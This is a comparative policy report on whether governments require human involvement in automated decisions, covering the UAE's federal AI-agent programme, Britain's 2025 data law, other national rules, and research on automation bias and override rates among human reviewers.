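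Every federal AI agent must also connect to what Al Olama called a control tower, which logs its actions and reasoning. People and other AI systems audit the logs continuously. The share that people can check depends on how many auditors there are. If agents carried out a million transactions a month and 20 auditors each checked 50 a day for 20 days, the auditors would check 20,000, or 2%. The government would rely on AI systems to detect problems in the other 98%.

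The livelihood rule could be the strongest protection in the Emirati plan, but it is unclear which decisions it covers. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) gives passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task. Work permits are harder to classify, because a foreigner cannot legally work in the UAE without one. A year before Al Olama spoke, the labour ministry launched Eye, a system that processes work permit applications without human intervention "except in exceptional cases", according to Khaleej Times' *AI-system to handle UAE work permit applications, reduce human intervention* (2025).

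The two are consistent if Eye approves applications whose documents match and sends every doubtful one to an official, because approving a permit does not take away anyone's livelihood. But if Eye can also reject an application because it misreads a certificate, it exceeds the limit the minister set. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether Eye can reject applications.

### Objecting to an agent

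The August guide says customers must be able to object to a result or correct it. It does not appear to specify who hears the objection, how soon, or whether the person keeps an existing permit in the meantime. Someone refused by an agent can presumably still make an ordinary complaint or go to court, as they could if an official had refused them.

Data protection law gives people a right to human review in the EU, but it is little help against automated government decisions in the UAE. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) excludes government data and government bodies that control or process personal data. The mother in the example therefore could not use it against the authority that issues residence permits, although an employee could use it against a private company.

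Al Olama said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible, not the agent. This is sensible, and it rules out the worst excuse, which is to blame the agent. The mother would still need a procedure for holding the institution responsible.

### What existed by late 2026

Up to September, the project's first phase had consisted of training staff, surveying services and setting priorities, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Ministries had submitted projects to launch in the next phase. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for federal bodies to build and run AI agents.

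The most visible product is Mira, an assistant through which people will be able to renew a passport, an identity card or a relative's residence permit in one conversation. Ministers demonstrated it on 23 November, but the first services will not open until March 2027 (WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026)). According to the official guide to Mira, as summarised in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), some procedures may still need the responsible authority to step in.

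Individual emirates have moved faster than the federal government. Abu Dhabi automatically renews certain licences, and in July Ajman used an agent to renew a trade licence, which it called the country's first such transaction. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services" in under 90 days. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) lists the 16 as one that activates a supply, two that respond to technical reports, and 13 that use a system for reconciling payments.

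That last figure depends heavily on what is counted. A utility can automate 76% of its services largely by automating how it matches payments to bills, which is useful but does not remove officials from decisions about anyone's entitlement. The federal target could be met in a similar way. In April the aim was autonomous decision-making, but the strategy approved in November refers to "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). A ministry might satisfy the later wording with an agent that drafts letters for an official to sign.

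At the start of the programme, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the Emirati company Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the 50% target was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He was less confident about full autonomy in complex areas because problems with trust and accountability remained unsolved. There are no known figures for how many federal decisions already take effect without an official's involvement, so it is too early to call the programme a success or a failure.

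### "Reckless", and the reply

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh called the plan "reckless" within weeks of its announcement. They worry that agents could repeat one error across thousands of cases. Agents also make decisions in sequence, each building on the last, and they fear that nobody will be able to trace the cause by the time the harm appears. They describe a migrant worker who loses his legal status because the system cannot read his employer's filings, and a widow whose pension stops because two databases conflict. They also object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, which they call a vendor's metric.

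Al Olama's remarks six months later address part of this, though he did not present them as a reply. Logging every step makes the sequence easier to reconstruct. The livelihood rule, if the government enforces it, should keep agents from stopping the widow's pension. The migrant worker has less protection, since residence permits are among the services planned for Mira. The rule helps him only if officials accept that losing his permit means losing his job.

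The objection about speed still applies. The November strategy aims to cut operation times by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. A ministry can easily measure time, but it can measure accuracy only if someone finds out which refusals were wrong.

### Britain changes the default

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, which generally restricts fully automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026.

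An organisation can now let software alone make a decision with significant effects if it has a lawful basis, such as a public authority's official task. Any use of personal data requires such a basis, but the organisation no longer also needs a contract, explicit consent or authorisation in law. A new lawful basis, covering a short list of "recognised legitimate interests", does not permit such decisions, but public authorities do not use it for their official tasks.

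In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. The organisation must

- tell the person about the decision,
- let her make representations about it,
- let her obtain human intervention, and
- let her contest it.

The main remaining restriction covers special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion. If a decision relies even partly on such data, software may make it alone only with explicit consent, or if both a contract or law provides the basis and the processing serves a substantial public interest.

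Ministers argued that the old article was confusing and that organisations avoided useful automation for fear of breaking it. They expected clearer rules to help economic growth and public services, and pointed out that people affected by automated decisions keep their right to human intervention. In December 2025, after the Act had passed, the European Commission renewed the decision that lets personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain, so it apparently did not think the change had severely weakened protection.

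### A council tax refusal

Suppose a man with a part-time job asks his council for help with a council tax bill of £1,500. Each English council writes its own scheme for people of working age, and his council's scheme takes 80% off the bill if weekly income is below £200. He normally earns £190 a week, but the payroll record shows £215 because it includes a one-off holiday payment. The council's program therefore rejects his application, and he could lose a £1,200 reduction.

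Under the old rule, the council could not easily have sent that refusal without an officer's involvement. Like other benefit offices, it would have needed legal authorisation to automate the decision, and the council tax legislation does not mention decisions by software. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, interpreted "authorised by law" broadly and accepted that a general statutory power might be enough if automation was a reasonable way to use it. A council willing to take the legal risk could have relied on that interpretation, but a cautious one would have had an officer confirm each refusal.

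Since February the council has been able to send the refusal overnight without relying on that argument, if the letter tells him the decision was automated and the council gives him a way to reach a person. If he replies, an officer who looks at two payslips will see the holiday payment, but the refusal stands if he doesn't.

| How the council decides | Under the old Article 22 | Since 5 February 2026 |
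|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, using income data only | The council needed authorisation in law | Allowed, with the four safeguards |
| Software refuses, using health data as well | Explicit consent, or a law and a substantial public interest | Much the same |
| An officer clicks "confirm" without looking | Probably fully automated, so the council needed authorisation | Still fully automated, so the four safeguards apply |
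| An officer examines the claim and decides | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

The second row may affect many claims, because council schemes often treat disabled people more generously, and a program that checks for a disability benefit is using health data. For these claims, the council would again have to ask whether the law authorises the automation, a question the Act was supposed to remove. It could instead have an officer decide these claims and automate the rest.

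The 2025 Act also changes only data protection law. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another authority, and a computer is none of these. A refused applicant could therefore argue that no one with the power to decide made the decision. National benefits do not have this problem, because since 1998 a statute has let a computer make the benefits minister's decisions if an officer is responsible for the computer. The 2025 Act probably changes less for that ministry than for councils.

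### How much involvement is meaningful

Under Article 22A, a decision is fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not define the phrase further, but anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached through profiling. Meaningful involvement is therefore harder to show when an officer follows a risk score than when an officer checks a calculation.

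The ICO's guidance on AI, written under the old rule, adds that reviewers must actively weigh the recommendation, not just give it a token review. The government has promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Article 22D lets the responsible minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. These could help a council that wants to know whether five minutes per file is enough. A future government could also use them to count a quick glance as meaningful involvement, and the people affected would then lose the four safeguards.

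The legal risk of nominal review has also fallen. Previously, a council whose officers approved refusals without reading them risked acting unlawfully. If a court now finds that the officers' review was nominal, the council only has to show that it offered the safeguards. Often it will not have done so, because it believed its officers were making the decisions and so never told applicants that the decisions were automated. But it can correct this for future decisions by rewriting the letter it sends to applicants.

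Campaigners such as Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group opposed the change because it leaves the person refused to read the letter, realise that something is wrong and object. People in debt or poor health are the least likely to do that. The campaigners are also right that the special categories do not include age, sex or income. The British housing benefit model scored claimants by age, gender and savings, and none of those inputs would have triggered the restriction. Equality law still forbids age and sex discrimination in many settings, but applicants will struggle to prove it if they don't know what information the model used.

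### A programme and a permission

The British Act sets no target and does not require councils to automate anything. A council can keep officers involved in every refusal without having to explain this to a minister. The UAE government, by contrast, has set a target share and a deadline for automation, and it judges ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the agents.

The UAE nevertheless considered how much harm a wrong decision would do, which the British Act does not take into account. UAE officials say they excluded 30% of services on that ground. The Act sorts decisions mainly by the kind of data they use, so it treats a refused parking permit and a stopped benefit alike if neither involves special category data. If the livelihood rule means what Al Olama said, a federal AI agent in the UAE would not be allowed to stop someone's income support, while British data protection law would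 let software do so, subject to the safeguards.

A British claimant, however, can ask the regulator or a court to enforce those safeguards, and only Parliament can remove them. The Emirati rule is so far known from a minister's conference remarks, in which he said it applied "especially at this point" because the technology's capabilities were still unknown. The government could relax the rule as it grows more confident in the agents, and someone refused by an agent would have no obvious way to hold the government to its earlier promise.

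## How the rules compare and whether they form a trend

Some governments let software refuse a benefit as long as a person reviews the refusal afterwards, while others reserve certain decisions for officials from the start. Canada is the clearest example of the second approach. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal institutions and sorts systems, including those that only assist an official's judgement, by their impact. A human must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

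The table sets Canada beside the jurisdictions described so far.

| | Decisions covered | Technology | When a person acts | That person's power | Exceptions | What the citizen can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Legal or similarly significant effects | GDPR: any software. AI Act: high-risk AI | On request; supervision of high-risk AI from December 2027 | Change the result; supervisors can also stop the system | Full automation allowed by law, contract or explicit consent | Human review and an explanation |
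| Germany | Administrative decisions | Any software | Before, if the law leaves a judgement or the case gives a reason | Decide the case | Separate rules for tax and social benefits | Objection, court, GDPR rights |
| France | Individual administrative decisions | Any algorithm | On appeal | Decide the appeal | No full automation with sensitive data or secret methods | Explanation of data, parameters and weights |
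| Sweden | Administrative decisions | Any software | Not fixed | Not fixed | None in the general clause | Appeal, access to official documents |
| Finland | Administrative matters | Fixed rules only | Before, if the case needs individual consideration; also on request | Assess the open points; decide the objection | Customs and tax | Free objection, notice of automation |
| United States | Loss of benefits; federal high-impact AI | Due process: any. Federal memorandum: AI | Before need-based welfare stops, if she asks; otherwise often after | Decide on the evidence | Waivers and pilots under the memorandum | Due process in court |
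| Canada | Federal decisions at the two highest impact levels | Systems that assist or replace judgement | Before | Make the final decision | Lower impact levels | Unclear; impact assessments are public |
| China | Major effects on a person's rights | Programs that analyse personal data | On request; before a camera fine, a check of the photograph | Not specified | Official secrecy | Explanation, refusal, lawsuit |
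| Kazakhstan | Decisions that change rights | Any software | On request | Review the result | Consent, or another law | Review involving the office, court |
| Uzbekistan | Accounts differ | AI | Apparently before | Not specified | Unclear | Untested |
| United Arab Emirates | Federal services | AI agents | In exceptional cases and, according to a minister, where livelihoods are at stake | Not specified | Unclear | Ordinary complaint or court |
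| United Kingdom | Significant effects | Any software | On request | Change the result | Stricter rule for health and other sensitive data | Notice, representations, human intervention, contest |

### A child benefit stopped by two databases

Suppose a mother receives €250 a month for her son. She moved three weeks ago, and the population register still lists her old address while the school database lists her in a different district. A program with one fixed rule treats the mismatch as proof that she has left the area and stops the payment overnight, even though she is still entitled to it.

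Under EU law the stop is unlawful unless a national law authorises such decisions and protects her. If such a law exists, nobody has to look at her case until she asks. The AI Act would probably add nothing, because a program that only compares two addresses is unlikely to count as AI.

Germany's rules are stricter, at least on paper. A contradiction between two public databases is surely a reason for an official to handle the case before payments stop, so stopping them automatically would be hard to defend. But this program treats the contradiction as proof, so it would not refer the case to anyone.

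An American agency would have to notify a recipient before stopping her benefits. If the benefits are need-based welfare, as in *Goldberg*, a person must hear her case before they stop, but only if she replies to the notice, which may have gone to her old address. If the benefits don't depend on need, a court might follow *Mathews* and allow the full hearing to take place after they stop.

British data protection law now allows an automated system to stop a person's payments based on her address, since an address is not sensitive data. A human must review the decision only if she asks. China's data law also allows the automated stop until she objects, but does not guarantee her the money in the meantime.

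In Kazakhstan, an automated decision to stop a person's payment is lawful only if she consented or another law provides for it. The agency would cite the public services law as that other law. The recipient could reply that she had not applied for anything, and that ending an existing payment is not the result of a service. If the agency wins, a human must examine the decision when she asks for a review.

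In Uzbekistan, losing the benefit affects her rights, so the restriction covers the decision under either reading of its scope. But the restriction applies only if the program counts as AI. If it does, an official would have to take part before the payment stops.

### Ten seconds and a click

An official who clicks "approve" ten seconds after each file appears could stop 2,880 payments in an eight-hour day.

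In the EU, including Germany, a decision probably still counts as fully automated if an official only clicks to approve it. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* treats a decision as partly human only if someone has the power to review the result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that power. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) describes an opposing view that the official is solely accountable even when their involvement is a formality.

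In Britain the click would not count as meaningful involvement, so the four safeguards would still apply. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), critics say the Act encourages token involvement. Their concern is understandable, because the right to information about the logic of a decision now covers only decisions that count as fully automated. If an agency persuades a court that its official's involvement was meaningful, it does not have to give the mother the safeguards or that information.

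The official's click doesn't affect an American claimant's right to a notice and a hearing. In China and Kazakhstan, it could leave a claimant worse off than if no official were involved, because the agency could argue that the decision was no longer *solely* automated and that she had therefore lost the rights that apply only to such decisions. Uzbek law has the same weakness if a click is enough to satisfy it.

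### From a French ban to a European exception

Many of these rules depend on the same word, "solely", and the history of the European rule partly explains why. In the 1970s the French press revealed that the government planned to link all its data on citizens through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI. The scandal led to France's data protection law of 1978. Djeffal traces the European rule to Article 2 of that law.

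The government's draft of 1976 covered courts and public offices, and parliament extended it to private bodies. The final text barred courts from using an automated profile, even as an aid, in decisions that assessed human behaviour. Public offices and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The parliamentary report mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", but acknowledged that human decisions were fallible. The ban might not have protected the mother, because it covered only decisions based on profiles, and an address mismatch is hardly a profile of anyone's personality.

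For years hardly anyone copied the French rule. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981, Convention 108, contained no such rule. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive with a clause that reads almost like a translation of the French one. The European Parliament added exceptions. In 1992 the Commission limited the clause to adverse decisions and warned that officials may give too much weight to the "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" of a computer's result, a problem now called automation bias.

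The rule in the final directive of 1995 was no longer limited to adverse decisions, and it let national laws authorise automated decisions. Every member state had to adopt a version of the rule. It affected few people because it was scarcely enforced until the GDPR replaced it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022).

In 2014 the European Parliament wanted the GDPR to go much further. It would have required profiling with significant effects to include a human assessment, and forbidden decisions based even *predominantly* on automated processing, but the negotiators dropped this. France ended up with a weaker version of its earlier rule. Lanna (2026), in *France*, writes that automated administrative decisions had been forbidden there until the GDPR let national legislatures authorise them.

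### Copies, relatives and look-alikes

Djeffal also compared the laws of countries outside the EU that belong to Convention 108, as they stood in 2020.

- Argentina, Morocco and Senegal had followed the original French ban.
- Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Monaco had rules identical or very close to the 1995 directive.
- Liechtenstein and Mauritius had matched theirs to the GDPR.
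- Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no rule on the subject.

Uruguay went further than any of them. Read literally, its law barred decisions with legal effects even when software only supported the official.

Svetlichnaya finds that EU rules also strongly influenced those of Brazil and pre-Brexit Britain. The influence on Britain is unsurprising, since it was a member state. Albania's data law of December 2024 explicitly states that it aligns with European rules, according to the think tank CEPA. CEPA suggests that countries copy Europe partly because they share its concerns and partly to keep data flowing.

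For China, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, the only evidence of GDPR influence is that the rules resemble it. Kazakhstan's drafters may well have consulted the GDPR, but people who face the same problem can also arrive at similar wording independently. American due process has a different origin, in disputes over welfare hearings.

### Two international texts, neither of them binding yet

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Canada, and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the EU, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according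 to the entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki, so it had not entered into force. China, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates had not signed.

Even if the convention were in force, it would not require an official to make any decisions. An early draft guaranteed an effective way to contest an AI decision. According to Svetlichnaya, the final text requires states to provide accessible remedies, enough information to contest the decision, and a way to complain to an authority. In one respect it covers more than the GDPR's Article 22, because it includes decisions that AI "substantially informed". The convention would help a claimant whose caseworker relied on a risk score, but probably not the mother, whose payment was stopped by simple data matching.

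UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It asks them to keep ultimate responsibility with humans, but it is not legally binding.

### The measures in date order

The table includes the permissions, relaxations and delays since 2017, as well as the new duties. People who speak of a global trend towards human control usually list only the duties.

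| Date | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Germany allows full automation where the law leaves no judgement | Permission with limits |
| May 2018 | The GDPR applies | Duty with exceptions |
| June–July 2018 | France and Sweden allow full automation | Permission |
| April 2019 | Canada issues its directive | New duty |
| November 2021 | China's data law takes effect | New duty, on request |
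| May 2023 | Finland allows rule-based automation | Permission with limits |
| 2024 | EU AI Act, first US memorandum, New York's act | New duties |
| April 2025 | The second US memorandum replaces the first | Relaxation |
| 2025 | Montana requires human review | New duty |
| November 2025 | Kazakhstan adds a ban to its data law | Duty with wide exceptions |
| January 2026 | Uzbekistan restricts decisions made solely by AI | New duty |
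| February 2026 | Britain permits most automated decisions by default | Relaxation |
| April 2026 | The United Arab Emirates sets its 50% target | Push to automate |
| July 2026 | Kazakhstan's Digital Code takes effect | New duty, on request |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones its high-risk duties | Delay |

Some of the laws in the table permit automation, others add safeguards, and several do both by authorising automation and providing for human review. Australia, which had perhaps the strongest reason to legislate, is missing from the table because it still has no general law. The countries are also not a random sample, so counting the laws of each type would be weak evidence of a trend.

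### What anyone has counted

No known cross-country count covers laws that require a person to be involved in automated government decisions. Counts of data protection laws are a poor substitute because such laws need not restrict automated decisions, and those in Mexico and Tunisia did not. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025) counted 172 countries with data protection laws as of March 2025, and IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* later counted 179 of 240 jurisdictions.

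The closest available comparison is *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which found that 53% of 135 countries had some framework on human oversight of AI, with rates of 84% in Europe, 38% in Africa and 25% in the Caribbean. These frameworks include non-binding strategies and aren't limited to government decisions. Some do create legal rights. Ethiopia's 2024 data law lets people request human intervention and contest a solely automated decision, and Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code lets them object and appeal to a regulator or a court. Peru requires human review of AI-based systems.

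Binding law has grown much more unevenly. Adams and colleagues compared their two editions and recorded 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable rules on one of the index's topics. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of them, because the index counts a single law separately for each member state and topic. The data end in September 2025, ten months before the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so the count includes some rules that do not yet apply.

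Practice lags further behind, with only 26% of the countries showing any government initiative on human oversight, such as a programme or an oversight body. Even if all of those countries also had a framework, more than half of the frameworks would have no visible initiative to support them.

The evidence indicates that more governments now promise some human control over automated decisions, most often a right to reach a person afterwards, but not that governments increasingly require a person to make the decision. Canada requires this for its most serious federal decisions, and Montana and Uzbekistan possibly do, but the US federal government and the UK have relaxed their rules.

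Fully automated services are even harder to count. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its algorithmic systems. In most of the others, a researcher would have to ask each agency how many benefit decisions take effect without an official, and the agency might not have counted them.

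## Whether officials catch the machine's mistakes

Most of the laws compared so far rely on a person to correct the software, either before a decision takes effect or after someone objects. But a reviewer can also overturn a correct decision. Whether review reduces errors therefore depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell when it is.

### When a second look adds errors

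Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. After the review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*).

The first term represents the errors the reviewer missed, and the second represents the errors the reviewer introduced. Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if *ce* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*).

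In a hypothetical example, a benefit office makes a million decisions a year, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. Officials check every decision, correct 30% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions. They remove 6,000 errors and add 9,800, so the total rises to 23,800. Even a 1% rate adds this many errors because the office makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one.

Suppose 100,000 of the decisions are adverse and 10% of those are wrong. The table shows how the same officials handle the wrong decisions and the correct ones.

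| | Adverse decisions | Favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Wrong before review | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors corrected | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors added | 900 | 8,900 |
| Wrong after review | 7,900 | 15,900 |

If the officials check only the adverse decisions, total errors fall from 20,000 to 17,900. Nearly all the damage in the first version came from checking the grants, where officials stopped 3,000 payments that were not due but wrongly refused 8,900 people who were entitled to the money.

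These officials reduce errors only if more than about 3.2% of the software's decisions are wrong, a threshold equal to *w* / (*c* + *w*). A review that helped when the software was new could therefore increase errors after the software improves. An official who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero and does not change the error rate.

In practice *c* probably falls as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a benefit refusal is a different task, but an official who has just approved 200 correct refusals in a row may well stop looking for errors.

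### Override rates in Poland, Spain and Pennsylvania

Governments rarely measure *c* or *w*. Some record how often officials depart from the system's recommendations, and this override rate is usually the only figure available.

Poland's system for profiling jobseekers has the lowest known rate of officials changing the computer's result. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry data from 2015 reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of the counsellors had changed a result at least once, so many were evidently willing to disagree with the computer.

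The software made it harder for counsellors to change a profile than to accept it. They could accept the result without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and a message warned them that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 each had an average of 234 unemployed people. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average that December, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each required question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

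Training materials included guidance on when counsellors might override a result, but the example was a mismatch between a jobseeker's attitude and his answers. This encouraged counsellors to doubt the jobseeker. A counsellor looking for people who exaggerate is unlikely to notice that the scoring itself treats a group unfairly.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The *External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so they could protect a woman whose risk the system had underestimated, and a mistaken change could at worst give a woman more protection than she needed.

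The highest of the three rates comes from Allegheny County, the area around Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff on its child welfare hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. Research at Carnegie Mellon University found that they disagreed with the score about a third of the time, the Associated Press reported in 2022. This rate is probably higher than the Polish one partly because the hotline workers had to make the decision themselves, with the score as one piece of information, whereas the Polish counsellors received a finished result and had to object if they disagreed.

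### What a low rate can hide

If a system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, officials who catch every error will override only 0.5% of its decisions, so a low override rate does not by itself prove that officials review decisions in name only.

Two offices can publish the same override rate but leave very different numbers of errors. When officials at the invented benefit office check everything, they change 15,800 decisions, or 1.58%, and leave 23,800 errors. If officials at a second office with the same software also changed 15,800 decisions but never spoiled a correct one, they would catch 79% of the software's errors and leave only 4,200.

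There is good reason to think that more than 0.58% of the results in Poland were wrong. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile, where they were offered almost no help. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

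But the low rate leaves out much of the counsellors' influence, because they also chose the answers that went into the computer. They asked open questions and matched each reply to a fixed list that the jobseeker could not see. The list of reasons for difficulty in finding work had 22 options, none of them homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless man she ticked "too much competition" if his only problem was having no address, and "lack of job-search skills" if it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person landed in the third profile whatever the score.

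A later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska 2022), found that officials who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it openly, and some worked around it instead. Jobseekers could not appeal or see which answers the counsellor had ticked. A workaround can help a jobseeker if the counsellor means well, but it can also push him into a category with no support. Neither kind of case appears in the 0.58%.

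A high rejection rate is just as hard to interpret, because hotline workers who reject a third of the scores might be using good judgement or acting on prejudice. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of Allegheny decisions and found evidence against prejudice. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points, though a smaller gap does not show that each decision was right.

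Later corrections are no better as a measure of whether officials catch the machine's mistakes. Michigan's two reversal rates, for example, came from groups of cases that may have differed from the start.

### Experiments in which someone knows the right answer

Measuring *c* and *w* requires knowing which decisions are wrong. This was possible in Allegheny by accident. Because of a technical fault, hotline workers there had seen some miscalculated scores, and researchers later worked out what those scores should have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where rejecting it needed a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had listened to the caller and could read the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit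 the case.

Radiologists did much worse in a laboratory test. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 of them 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The EDPS cites this study as evidence that experience alone does not protect people from automation bias.

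Public decisions may work differently. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert.

- With 605 participants, they found no extra trust in the algorithm.
- With 904 participants, they again found none. But people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group a person belonged to, whether an algorithm or an expert had given it. The researchers call this selective adherence.
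- With 1,345 civil servants, they found neither pattern.

The last experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how long such alertness lasts. Selective adherence would be a serious problem for review, because reviewers would let through the errors that affect groups already under suspicion.

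The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025, as summarised by the EDPS). In the study, 1,400 professionals made decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations and some without. One of the two systems tested was designed to reduce bias, and the other was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

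One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. A recruiter who reads a woman's application and a recommendation to reject it can usually find some weakness that justifies the rejection. Only the totals show that the system rejects equally qualified women more often than men. A benefits official who reviews one refusal at a time has the same difficulty, so individual review is a weak safeguard against bias even when the official is fair-minded.

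Most of these experiments used scores or short predictions. A language model can also write out reasons, which may make its errors harder to catch. In a 2021 study that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments.

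In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

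This was a small trial with doctors, and no similar trial with benefit officials is known. An official reviewing a drafted refusal might do better than the doctors did, because the law often gives a clear answer. But doctors can check the machine's reasoning against their medical training, while a new caseworker may have learned most of what she knows about the benefit from the machine's drafts.

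### Better than the official, worse than the software

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such research. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the results mostly predate current language models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

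Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. They also note that humans and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but showed gains when the human was stronger. A better model can therefore lead to a worse combination.

Suppose officials alone decide 80% of claims correctly, the software alone decides 90%, and the two together decide 86%. A ministry that replaces its paper process with the combination gains six percentage points, while one that already runs the software and adds reviewers loses four. Whether a government can say that human oversight improves decisions therefore depends on which comparison it makes.

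The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. As the EDPS quotes her, the human monitor has "been given an impossible task".

The meta-analysis averages over many kinds of task and compares accuracy across whole sets of cases, so it does not show that reviewers are useless in government. Lawmakers may reasonably give more weight to one family that wrongly loses its income than to four that receive a little too much. Still, the result is a reason not to send every decision to an official on the assumption that a second opinion can only help.

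### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an unchecked assumption that people can do the overseeing. If people usually can't, the requirement not only fails but also makes a bad system look safe. An agency can then buy software it could not otherwise defend and, when the software causes harm, blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Wilson and colleagues quote Green as writing that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

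Green wants institutions to do the work that the rules now assign to individual officials. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show why it is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan.

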